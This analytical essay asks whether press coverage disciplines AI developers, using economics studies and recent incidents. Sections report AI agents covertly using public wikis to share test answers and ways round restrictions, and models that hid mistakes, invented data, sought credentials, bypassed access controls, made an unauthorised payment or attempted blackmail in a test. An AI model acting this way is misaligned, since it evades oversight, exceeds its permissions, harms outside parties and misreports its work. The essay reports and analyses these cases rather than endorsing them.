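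An AI developer can offer a reporter an interview with its chief executive or an early look at a new model, and can stop making such offers after a hostile article. Reporters who cover the company every week have the most access to lose. They are also the reporters an unhappy employee is most likely to know, so an outlet cannot solve the problem just by assigning someone without contacts. Kelsey Piper's story about OpenAI's exit agreements depended on former employees, so OpenAI could not punish her by cutting off her sources.

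Sources with a grievance against a developer, such as rivals, activists and people suing it, also bargain with reporters and have reasons to give them the most damaging version of events. Access can therefore bias coverage against a company as well as in its favour.

### Owners and donors

Dyck and Zingales suggest that these bargains can settle into two stable patterns. Where most newspapers are honest, a competitor is likely to publish a story that one paper suppresses, and that paper then loses credibility. A single paper gains little by being honest where most are dishonest, because readers trust none of them. Competition and independent ownership make the honest pattern more likely, which fits the evidence that newspaper closures matter most in places with only one newspaper. Many national and specialist publications cover the large AI developers, so a story is hard to suppress once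 two of them have it.

A company can also buy the outlet. OpenAI has reportedly bought TBPN, a talk show about the technology business. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of what new owners do. It examines local television stations acquired by the three largest American television conglomerates. All three owners gave more time to advertisements during local news. Coverage of local events and politics also changed considerably, but the direction depended on the owner.

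Viewers hardly reacted. The researchers, quoted in Chicago Booth Review, warn that this leaves owners freer to interfere with editorial decisions. If OpenAI made TBPN's coverage of the company gentler, most of the audience would probably keep watching.

A talk show was never likely to uncover a neglected safety test, so little investigative reporting would be lost. The purchase could matter more for access, because executives who can reach investors and engineers through their own show have less need to talk to sceptical reporters, who then have less to bargain with. Elon Musk's SpaceX is in a stronger position because it owns X, a social network where many people find and discuss news about AI.

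Some funding for AI journalism comes from people who worry about the technology. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit funded by philanthropists, pays reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms. It also publishes Transformer, which reported on how much OpenAI's two boards overlapped. AI companies object that donors who already believe AI is dangerous are paying for coverage that agrees with them.

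It is reasonable to worry that donors who fund reporters influence coverage, as people worry that advertisers do. As with advertisers, one could test this by comparing how reporters with the funding and colleagues without it cover the same event. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for grants. A donor who pays a grant in advance has less control over any particular story than an advertiser, who can cancel next week. But donors choose which reporters to support, and a reporter who wants the grant renewed may think about what the donor would like to read.

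### Competition for attention

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, and the American television networks did not cover the storm. They had covered an Indian storm of similar size about a year earlier, when there was less other news. The American ambassador declared that earlier storm a disaster two days after it struck, which released aid. The victims of the 1999 storm received no American government aid.

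Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, examined 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. American television networks covered about 10% of them, and the US government's disaster office sent relief to 19%. Severe disasters attract both coverage and aid, so to isolate the effect of coverage on relief, the economists used the Olympic Games and "news pressure" as instruments. They measured news pressure as the number of minutes that evening news programmes gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster.

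When news pressure was 2.4 minutes higher, the probability of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and the probability of relief fell by 3. If other news affects relief only by crowding out coverage, the size of the effect follows from dividing one number by the other:

**effect of coverage on relief ≈ 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75**

About three-quarters of the disasters that lost coverage to other news also lost relief. The full calculation gives 68 percentage points, with a standard error of 25, so the true figure could be much lower. The estimate also applies only to borderline disasters, because a huge earthquake gets coverage and aid even during the Olympics. Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect across all disasters is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

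Officials might also have been distracted by the same events as the networks. To check this, the economists removed the third of each year's disasters with the highest news pressure. The effect was at least as large among the rest. A dull news day probably wouldn't make an official more generous unless the networks had used the spare time to cover the disaster.

The networks also preferred certain kinds of disaster. A drought had to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. A chatbot that harms vulnerable users one at a time resembles a drought, while the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face was more like a volcano. A skipped safety test offers nothing to film. Dyck and Zingales quote the president of NBC News as saying that "television can't do facts" without images, which was his explanation for why television had neglected the American savings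 and loan crisis of the 1980s.

Unlike a half-hour news broadcast, news websites have no fixed length, so a busy day is less likely to keep an AI story from appearing somewhere. But readers' time is still limited, and a developer can exploit this by publishing an awkward safety report on the day a rival releases a major model.

Eisensee and Strömberg found that the networks were about 7% more likely to cover a disaster if they had reported one of the same type on another continent within the previous three days. If coverage of AI incidents follows the same pattern, a small failure at one developer may become news because a competitor has just had a large one.

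Demand also depends on the market. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Challenges to Business in the Twenty-First Century* argues that the business press will never defy market sentiment for long, because its readers share it. During an AI boom, investors may have little interest in articles about inadequate testing. They would become more interested after a crash, but by then the developers would have released the models.

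### Exaggerated and misdirected coverage

Coverage disciplines a company only if careless conduct produces worse coverage than careful conduct. Suppose that a manager could gain 10 by skipping safety tests, and that a damaging story would cost 40. If the probability of such a story is 0.3 for a careless company and zero for a careful one, skipping the tests has an expected cost of 12, and the manager runs them. Now suppose that reporters also make false or exaggerated accusations, so that a careful company has a 0.2 probability of the same damage. The extra cost of being careless is now only

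**(0.3 − 0.2) × 40 = 4**

and the manager skips the tests. The company has more bad press to fear than before, but it can avoid less of it by behaving well. Exaggeration may also make audiences less willing to believe the next accurate story.

Accurate reporting can also have bad effects if it focuses on the wrong thing. After the tuna companies promised to stop buying tuna caught by killing dolphins, some environmentalists complained that the boats had moved to the western Pacific, where tuna fishing killed species that were actually endangered. In Britain, reports in the 1990s made carefully qualified recommendations about how companies should run their boards. According to Dyck and Zingales, the press turned these into simple rules, which companies came under intense pressure to follow. When *Business Week* began ranking American business schools partly by surveying students, schools took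 teaching more seriously, but some also coached students on how to answer the survey.

Crude coverage can still do good. In 1990 Allied, an American chemicals company, ranked third on a list of the country's largest polluters that environmental groups had given to the press. The company then more than tripled its spending on environmental controls and voluntary clean-up. But that list counted the pollution itself, or something close to it, and reporters have no comparable figure for the danger posed by an AI model. They can easily show that a chatbot will tell an offensive joke, and a developer that keeps getting caught this way may move engineers to that problem from a more serious one that reporters cannot see.

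Companies also adapt what they announce. *A theory of financial media* presents a mathematical model in which journalists choose which corporate announcements to report, and companies manipulate their announcements in anticipation. Journalists respond by favouring negative news, which companies have manipulated less. In the model, companies manipulate announcements more than they would without journalists, but share prices are still more informative on average.

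An AI developer can also avoid producing the bad news. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test the company had designed, and the result made headlines around the world. A developer that had never run such a test would have had nothing to disclose, and one that had run it but not published the result would probably have avoided the headlines too. If the press treats openly reported test results as scandals and ignores the absence of testing, developers have a reason to test less or publish less.

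## When a published story gets a decision reversed

After a damaging story appears, a company can reverse the decision, defend it or wait for readers to lose interest. The Russian study by Dyck and colleagues is the best evidence on how often coverage leads to a reversal. Russian courts were easy to corrupt in the late 1990s and shareholders had few other remedies, so when a company did back down, there were fewer explanations besides press coverage than there would have been in the United States.

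### Ninety-eight abuses in Russia

The economists drew their cases from a weekly bulletin in which the investment bank Troika Dialog listed anything companies had done that might hurt outside shareholders. The bulletin stopped in July 2002 because the bank's clients disliked the publicity and lobbied against it. The economists read the issues from December 1998 onwards and found 480 events. They were left with 98 abuses after removing updates of earlier events, minor matters such as short delays in publishing accounts, actions by the government rather than by insiders, and cases too unclear to judge.

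Some companies stopped shareholders from voting. On the day of a shareholders' meeting in 1999, the oil company Tomskneft moved it to a place too far away for most shareholders to reach in time. The few who were present approved a share issue that reduced the value of everyone else's holding. Other companies took the money more directly, for example by selling assets cheaply to firms that their managers owned. A common method was to issue new shares to insiders at a very low price. If outside shareholders own 10% of a company and the insiders double the number of shares by giving themselves new ones for nothing, the outsiders are left with 5% and lose half their investment. The economists measured the severity of such an abuse by this maximum possible loss.

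They then followed each case for a year. A company scored 2 if it reversed the decision, changed the terms significantly, or changed its rules or managers so that a repeat was unlikely. It scored 1 for a partial correction and 0 if the decision went through as planned. Eleven cases scored 2 and 17 scored 1, so shareholders got at least some redress in 28 of the 98 cases.

From one month before the announcement to two months after it, the *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered only 17 of the 98 abuses. Companies at least partly backed down in 10 of those 17 (59%), compared with 18 of the other 81 (22%).

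The economists then controlled for the type and severity of the abuse, the company's size, whether it produced oil or gas, its level of foreign ownership, and whether the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) had lent it money. One more article in either newspaper still raised the probability of a full reversal by about 5 percentage points, a considerable difference given that only 11% of the abuses were fully reversed. The result also held when they controlled for how often the two newspapers had mentioned each company in early 1998, before the abuses, which suggests that the effect was not just due to famous companies being more careful.

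The scoring may be flawed because the economists learned how each case ended from the Russian and English-language press. If a company that nobody was writing about quietly dropped a share issue, they could have missed it, which would make coverage look more effective than it was.

### What Hermitage did for reporters

The economists used the Hermitage Fund's shareholdings at the end of 1998, the earliest they could obtain, as their instrument for press coverage. A company's size and its earlier newsworthiness were the main predictors of how much coverage an abuse received. Even so, a one-standard-deviation increase in Hermitage's stake almost doubled the expected number of articles.

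Hermitage achieved this by doing much of the reporters' work. Its head of research bought Moscow's entire company registration database from a street hawker and used it to find out who owned the firms taking assets from Gazprom. The fund put the results into a 41-page presentation with sources. At first it gave a whole story to one reporter, who often decided it was too complicated to pursue. Later it gave a reporter a small part and warned that a competitor would get it in three days. Lawsuits also helped, because a journalist who reports an allegation made in court runs less risk of a libel claim.

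On 25 October 2000 the *Financial Times* reported that relatives of Gazprom's past and present managers owned more than half of a pipeline builder to which Gazprom had awarded large contracts. Two days later the market regulator confirmed that it had asked Gazprom to explain.

When the economists used only the coverage that Hermitage's 1998 holdings predicted, the effect remained positive and statistically significant. A one-standard-deviation increase in that coverage raised the probability of a reversal by 50%. With so few covered cases, the true figure could be much smaller or larger, and the fund's other activities may explain part of the increase.

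### Why the Russian newspapers had no effect

Coverage in Russian newspapers had no detectable effect on whether a company backed down. Perhaps nobody believed the newspapers, since rival businessmen used the ones they owned to attack each other. In that case, pᵢ was too low in the manager's calculation. Or managers may not have cared what Russian readers thought, which would mean RCᵢ was too low.

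Dyck and colleagues separated these explanations by looking at *Vedomosti*, a Russian-language business newspaper that the *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* published jointly. It had much of those papers' credibility but reached only people in Russia. Its coverage had no detectable effect either. They conclude that the pressure came from British and American readers, although a sample of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

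Russian companies needed those readers because the government's 1998 default had largely cut them off from foreign capital. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who ran the oil company Yukos, used to avoid journalists. In August 1999 Western newspapers reported allegations that several Russian companies had laundered money through the Bank of New York. Yukos feared that American officials would take the reports seriously, so it hired a Western public relations agency and began to court investors. Khodorkovsky later said he kept Yukos public and open partly because it needed cheap capital and because the state would find a private company easier to nationalise.

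Social standing mattered too. The World Economic Forum withdrew its invitation to the industrialist Oleg Deripaska after the press reported lawsuits that accused him of bribery and money laundering.

An AI developer depends on different readers, and may care more about an article that its engineers or a few large investors will read than about a television report with a hundred times the audience. The Russian result suggests that the size of an audience matters little unless the company needs something from it.

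### Officials did half the work

The economists also sorted the successful cases by what seemed to have decided them. Officials intervened in half, with regulators accounting for 36% and politicians for 14%. In another 29%, the coverage strengthened somebody already fighting the company, such as the EBRD, which was opposing a share issue at the truck maker Kamaz. The company appeared to change course on its own in only 21% of cases. This breakdown seems to include reversals that the two foreign newspapers never covered, so it is only a rough guide to how their articles worked.

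Some of the officials already wanted to act. Bill Browder, Hermitage's head, says Dmitry Vasiliev, the market regulator, blocked a share issue once the fund had drawn enough attention to it. Vasiliev was afraid of the powerful businessmen involved and could not be seen to start the dispute, so he asked Browder several times to raise particular points in the press. Browder had every reason to exaggerate his own importance, but the story is plausible. At the electricity company UES, Vladimir Putin used bad coverage in the West to weaken its chairman, a political rival.

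If reversals often depended on officials, a newspaper story about an AI developer may achieve little where no official is able or willing to intervene.

Dyck and colleagues also looked for signs that managers were learning. In the first half of 1999, about 15% of the companies in Hermitage's original portfolio committed an abuse, compared with 4% of other companies that the bulletin mentioned. By the end of the period, these figures had fallen to zero and less than 1%. The rate fell more at Hermitage's companies, which would be expected if their managers had come to fear exposure. But those companies also started with a higher rate, and a group that starts with an unusually bad six months will usually improve.

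The economists warn against applying their numbers elsewhere. Russian companies badly needed foreign money and did not yet know how to respond to bad press. Hermitage was also an unusual source because it could not profit from a falling share price, which made its accusations more believable. Browder was a foreigner who did not depend on the Russian elite for friends, but he still needed a bodyguard, and Russia refused to let him back into the country in 2005.

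One condition from Dyck and colleagues probably does carry over, namely that the public must share the norm a company has broken. Most people agree that managers should not steal from shareholders, but there is less agreement about how many weeks of testing an AI model needs.

### An audit that named three companies

An outsider can also put pressure on a company by publishing a test of its product. In February 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. It named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. All three companies' products made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin, and the results received wide news coverage.

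*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named. The table gives the error rates for women with darker skin.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
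| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions and improved substantially, while Amazon and Kairos, the other two, had error rates close to those the named companies had before the audit. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so this isn't a true difference-in-differences comparison. They might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew which set of photographs the auditors used and may have paid special attention to it.

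The comparison measures the effect of a public audit, and newspaper coverage was only one part of it. Buolamwini and Gebru had sent their results to the companies before publication, so some engineers may have started work before any reporter contacted the companies.

Amazon disputed the new results when they appeared in January 2019. It said the researchers had tested an outdated version, and that guessing a person's sex was different from recognising a face. An outsider could repeat the test but could not easily settle which test mattered.

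The named companies had needed only months to improve their models, which also made their products better, but larger concessions, such as giving up customers, took two more years and a national protest movement. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year. Amazon extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed a person's sex.

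### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI took over DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers. An agent is a model that can carry out a task in many steps, for instance by searching the web. These agents were taking a test that allowed web access, and they used the wiki as a message board to exchange answers and advice on getting around restrictions.

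SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) dates the agents' first edit to 24 May. A volunteer moderator noticed the activity in June and began deleting pages. On 21 June someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco visited the wiki, and the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI made no public statement about the incident for more than ten weeks.

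*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the messages in late August while looking for unauthorised behaviour by AI systems. With two colleagues, they reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

On **4 September**, the researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale Collective, published their report. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), published the same day, drew on the report and two people familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026) quoted OpenAI's reply that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not reviewed. OpenAI also said that Reuters and the researchers had refused to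 show it the report.

On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged the episode and admitted that it had not disclosed it. The company said it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour a model's developers did not intend, "largely as a research question", and so had described it in research publications rather than announcing each case. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define standards for sharing incidents. OpenAI promised a framework within weeks.

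On 9 September, Reuters followed up with a report, citing the researchers, that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites in a similar way (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). A day later, OpenAI had still acknowledged only the German wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers were by then finding traces on many sites, but that most of the finds were small and most of the newest sites had not yet been traced to any particular company.

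On 16 September, OpenAI published the framework along with reports on six other incidents. In these, models hid mistakes, invented data, searched for credentials they had no permission to use, or communicated through channels that were supposed to be closed to them.

**16 October.** OpenAI's disclosure page now listed 19 cases.

News outlets gave different figures for the number of messages. Stanciuc reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, while SiliconANGLE reported about 18,000 posts in total, about 17,000 of them on that wiki and the rest on other sites. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* attributes all 18,000 to the German wiki, which appears to be a mistake. The differences matter little, since the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

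### Whether OpenAI told its staff to keep quiet

OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. Reuters also reported that some investigators inside OpenAI wanted to examine the activity more closely, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Agents Break Out of Testing and Hijack German Wiki*. OpenAI said that it had worked with outside experts on relevant incidents and that its legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

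These denials are about lawyers, but the employees blamed executives, so part of the accusation remains unanswered. However, the accusation comes from people Reuters did not name, and it does not rest on signed documents like those Kelsey Piper obtained about OpenAI's exit agreements. Both accounts could also be partly true. An executive might sincerely have regarded the wiki as a research matter and still have told employees not to discuss it while the company was dealing with its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

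The wiki's public records made it hard for OpenAI to deny that the agents were its own. About half of their usernames referred to the company, nearly all the edits came from Microsoft data centres of the kind it uses, and visitors from its network had arrived just before the activity stopped. Reuters' sources added that people at OpenAI had known about the activity and chosen not to announce it, which the records could not prove.

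### Whether the press changed OpenAI's disclosure

The timing suggests that publication made a difference. OpenAI did not disclose the incident for more than ten weeks after somebody on its network visited the wiki, then acknowledged it the day after the story appeared. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, said that he and his colleague Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer.

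It is less clear how much of the framework was a response to the story. OpenAI published it, with six written reports, only 11 days after promising it, which suggests that some of the work already existed. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company committed to the framework in response to the wiki incident. But a month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) traced the disclosure page to the Hugging Face breach in July. That breach had already brought official investigations, so OpenAI probably had reasons to review its disclosure policy before the researchers looked at DseWiki.

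European regulators may also have played a part. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If OpenAI filed it before 4 September, the company was already dealing with a regulator and the press deserves less credit. If it filed afterwards, the story may have prompted the report as well.

Even an early report would not have informed the public, because reports under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI go to officials and are not published. The code, which OpenAI has signed, requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. The Next Web adds that a neglected wiki full of messages fits neither category well, so OpenAI had a point when it complained that no clear standard covered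 the case.

The press therefore most likely made OpenAI disclose this incident, and hastened and perhaps broadened a public system for disclosing others.

### What the framework requires

Any OpenAI employee can now flag a possible incident for review by the safety and alignment teams. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how these teams sort cases into three tracks. If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI promises to publish it within six business days. If it needs a minor investigation, the limit is twelve business days. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer. If a reviewer decides against publishing a case, employees who disagree can appeal to senior leaders.

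The slow track is generally for complex cases that involve other organisations. The wiki incident would probably have gone there, so the six-day and twelve-day limits would not have applied to the case that led OpenAI to promise the framework. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it can also delay the details for legal or security reasons. The arrangement is voluntary. Employees have a right to appeal to executives, but this may not reassure those who say that executives silenced them.

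The framework did produce disclosures. Thirteen more cases appeared in the month after the first six, several of them embarrassing. OpenAI classed two of the four cases it added in the week of 16 October as critical. In one, a model got around the access controls of a government statistics website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI did not name the website. In another case that week, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use.

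All four incidents happened in June, but OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. A deadline that starts when an employee flags a case cannot help if nobody has noticed the case. The affected organisations could wait as long as the public to find out. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and nobody told the government until September.

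OpenAI has shown some signs of reporting incidents faster. The most recent case on the page dated from 6 October, so OpenAI had published it within ten days. But outsiders were still finding incidents. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) stresses that Wikimedia, not OpenAI, discovered and reported this.

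A count of published incidents can therefore mislead in either direction. Nineteen cases in a month could mean that OpenAI's models are behaving worse, that the company is looking harder for incidents, or that it is publishing ones it would once have kept private. Most of the incidents happened before the framework existed, so worse behavior is unlikely to explain the rise in disclosures.

### Anthropic's draft bill

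On 16 October 2026, a month after OpenAI published its framework, Politico published a leaked, confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The leak embarrassed Anthropic, and safety advocates said the bill was weaker than the main one already under consideration. Under Anthropic's bill, the people who evaluate AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent and catastrophic risk.

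The bill would also have overridden some state laws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic responded that the wording of this part was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

This is weaker evidence of discipline than the wiki case. Anthropic promised to redraft one part to make its wording more precise, which it could do without giving up the substance. Bills also change many times before Congress votes on them, so staff or legislators might have objected to the same passage in private. The leak let critics object before the text had a sponsor and a bill number. Anthropic has more to lose than most companies from looking insincere about regulation, because it presents itself as the developer that takes safety most seriously.

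### Audience, cost and proof

The cases differ in who was watching, in what the company had to give up, and in whether it could dispute the facts.

| Decision | Audience that probably mattered | Cost of correcting it | Could the company deny the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuses of Russian shareholders | Foreign investors, and officials who cared about opinion abroad | Often a large gain for insiders | Seldom, once Hermitage had supplied documents |
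| Errors in face analysis | Customers | Some engineering, for a better product | No, but Amazon disputed the choice of test |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Current and former staff | A threat that OpenAI said it had never carried out | No, the papers had signatures |
| OpenAI's silence about the wiki | Officials and researchers | Staff time and more embarrassing stories | No, the wiki's records were public |
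| Wording of Anthropic's bill | Legislators and safety advocates | Redrafting a passage | No, Politico had the text |

None of the AI companies' corrections required withdrawing a profitable product or letting a competitor get ahead. This fits the rule that a manager should reverse a decision only when doing so repairs enough damage to outweigh the lost gain.

The Russian companies sometimes gave up a great deal, and the more shareholders stood to lose from a cheap share issue, the more likely a company was to back down. This fits the rule, even though a larger loss for shareholders usually meant a larger gain for the insiders, because a larger loss also made shareholders angrier and gave a regulator a clearer case.

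No such link exists when a developer skips a safety test. The gain from releasing a model a month early may be enormous, while the people at risk do not know they are at risk and have not yet lost anything. Reporters would have to persuade an audience to care about harm that might not happen.

Inadequate testing would also be harder to prove. In each of the AI cases, readers could check the evidence, such as a signature, a database of edits or the text of a bill. A developer that tested a model too little can reply that its experts considered the testing sufficient, much as Amazon replied that the auditors had tested the wrong thing. Even if a leaked schedule showed that testing took two weeks instead of six, people could still disagree about whether two weeks was enough.

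The corrections in the AI cases were all cheap and the facts were all difficult to deny, so these cases cannot show which condition mattered more. A more revealing case would be one where reporters had undeniable evidence of a dangerous shortcut and the only remedy was to delay a model the developer was counting on for revenue.

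## How customers, investors and staff make bad press costly

A damaging story costs a company something only if it changes how people deal with the company. This cost is RCᵢ in the manager's calculation, and researchers can estimate it from share prices. A share is a claim on future profits, so if investors expect customers to leave or lenders to charge more, they will pay less for the shares as soon as the news is out.

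### Measuring a lost reputation

Researchers first estimate what the shares would have done without the news. They look at how the company's shares usually move with the market, and use this to predict the return on the day of the story. The gap between the actual and predicted returns is called the abnormal return. They then subtract the direct costs:

**reputational loss = abnormal fall in the company's value − fines − compensation**

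Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% the market moves. On the day a newspaper reports that it sold a faulty product, the market falls 1% and the shares fall 6.2%. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 percentage points of this, which leaves an abnormal fall of 5%, or $500 million. If the company must pay a $60 million fine and $90 million in compensation, the remaining $350 million is the reputational loss.

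Any loss that the researcher doesn't subtract is counted as reputational loss. After an accounting fraud, for example, the shares would fall even if nobody thought worse of the company, because the false accounts had inflated the price. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, were the first to allow for this. They estimated the inflation from the assets that each company later wrote off.

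One study began with all 585 American enforcement actions for false accounts between 1978 and 2002, and had enough data to break down the losses at 384 companies. These companies lost 38% of their value on average. Correcting the false accounts explained about 25% of the total loss of $152.5 billion, legal penalties about 9%, and lost reputation the remaining two-thirds. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when investors found out, another 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation.

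A few enormous frauds dominate these totals, so the mean loss was $397 million while the median was $21 million. About half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so some of the loss attributed to reputation may instead reflect investors discovering that the business was bad. But among the 194 companies that survived, reputation made up an even larger share of the loss, 73%.

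### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

American fraud cases come out in stages, and investors may guess the next stage before it is announced. British regulators used to keep an investigation secret until they announced the penalty, which avoided this problem. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied those announcements from 2001 to 2011. They excluded cases that had leaked or coincided with other company news, which left 40.

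In 26 of these cases the victims were customers or investors. Typical offences were selling people unsuitable financial products and telling the market important news too late. The companies' shares fell by an average of 2.62% over three days. Fines and compensation came to 0.31% of company value, and the remaining 2.31% was reputational loss.

In the other 14 cases, the company had harmed people it did not trade with, for example by neglecting its checks against money laundering. Fines were slightly larger relative to the company's value, but the shares rose by 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

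Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about five times the fine and compensation combined. The figure usually quoted, about nine times, compares the loss with the fine alone.

Fourteen cases is a small sample, and half were failures to report transactions properly, which would anger few people outside banking. Pollution is a better test because its victims attract more sympathy. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that polluters' shares lost about as much value as the legal penalties would cost the companies.

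*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, as summarized by the asset manager Mirova, covers 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measures share prices around the first press report of each. Reports of an allegation cut the company's value by 1.69% on average. Without the cases that the press first reported at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, and even that could have been chance. The size of the fall depended on the eventual fine or damages, not on the type of harm.

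| Who was harmed | Cases | Average change in share value | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors, by false accounts | 384 | −38% | Two-thirds of the loss |
| Customers or investors of British companies | 26 | −2.62% | 2.31% of company value |
| Third parties, by British companies | 14 | +0.24% | None detected |
| Third parties, by pollution | 478 | −1.69% after an allegation | None detected |

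All the pollution cases had been in the press, so publicity alone was not enough to damage the companies' reputations with their trading partners. Someone who lives downstream of a chemical plant may be furious, but probably doesn't buy industrial chemicals. The plant's customers have no reason to expect worse chemicals because the river is dirty, but they would have a reason to go elsewhere if they learned that the company had lied about its products.

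Attitudes to pollution have changed since 2000, so the result might have changed too. Flammer (2013) studied *Wall Street Journal* stories about companies' environmental conduct from 1980 to 2009 and found that share prices reacted more strongly to harmful conduct over time. But investors may simply have expected larger fines. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the original study with newer data and did subtract the penalties. It again found no significant reputational loss on average, and the falls in share prices had become smaller.

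If AI developers resemble these companies, bad press should hurt them most when their own users are the victims. When a coding agent deletes a customer's database or a chatbot leaks private conversations, other customers have reason to worry that the same will happen to them. Karpoff and colleagues also found larger reputational losses at companies that, like AI developers, do research and development or have many intangible assets. Customers of such companies have to take more on trust.

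Coverage should hurt a developer much less when its model helps a criminal attack a stranger, or when it takes a small risk of a disaster ten years away. In a VoxEU column, Armour, Mayer and Polo argue that regulators should impose much larger penalties for this kind of harm, since the market imposes almost none.

### Would a catastrophe ruin the company?

One might reply that an AI developer's shareholders already have every reason to insist on safety, because a serious AI disaster would destroy the company responsible. An AI developer might not survive causing a pandemic, whereas a chemical company can survive polluting a river.

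But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can gain $2 billion from a shortcut that carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident causing $5 trillion of damage and bankrupting the company.

- The expected damage to everyone is $5 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $5 billion.
- The expected loss to shareholders is $1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion.

The shortcut is worth taking for shareholders, even though its expected harm is more than twice its expected benefit. Shareholders bear a smaller share of the harm as the possible disaster gets larger.

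The press could still help by correcting shareholders' estimate of the risk. If reporters showed that the real chance of an accident was 1 in 300, shareholders would put their expected loss at about $3.3 billion and would want the company to avoid the shortcut for their own sake. But investors would have to believe the reporters over the company's own experts about an event that has never happened.

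Competition weakens the reply further. If a rival is likely to take the same shortcut, and an accident there would bring down the whole industry, the careful developer's shareholders bear much of the risk anyway.

The argument fails completely for human extinction. Investors who refuse to buy shares in a developer because the developer might kill everyone are no better off if it does, so those who care only about money should ignore that possibility when valuing the shares.

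### Customers and the Pentagon contract

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models to the Pentagon. Anthropic had just refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Many people accused OpenAI of taking work that a more principled competitor had turned down, and some called for a boycott.

App data give some idea of what customers did. According to Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026), US deletions of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on the Saturday compared with the previous day. From then until Tuesday 3 March, daily deletions averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. Claude also overtook ChatGPT in US downloads.

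These are large changes in a number that may have started small. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, four days at three times that rate would remove an extra eight users in 1,000, or 0.8%. Some people who deleted the app may have kept using ChatGPT in a browser, and deleting the app does not cancel a paid subscription.

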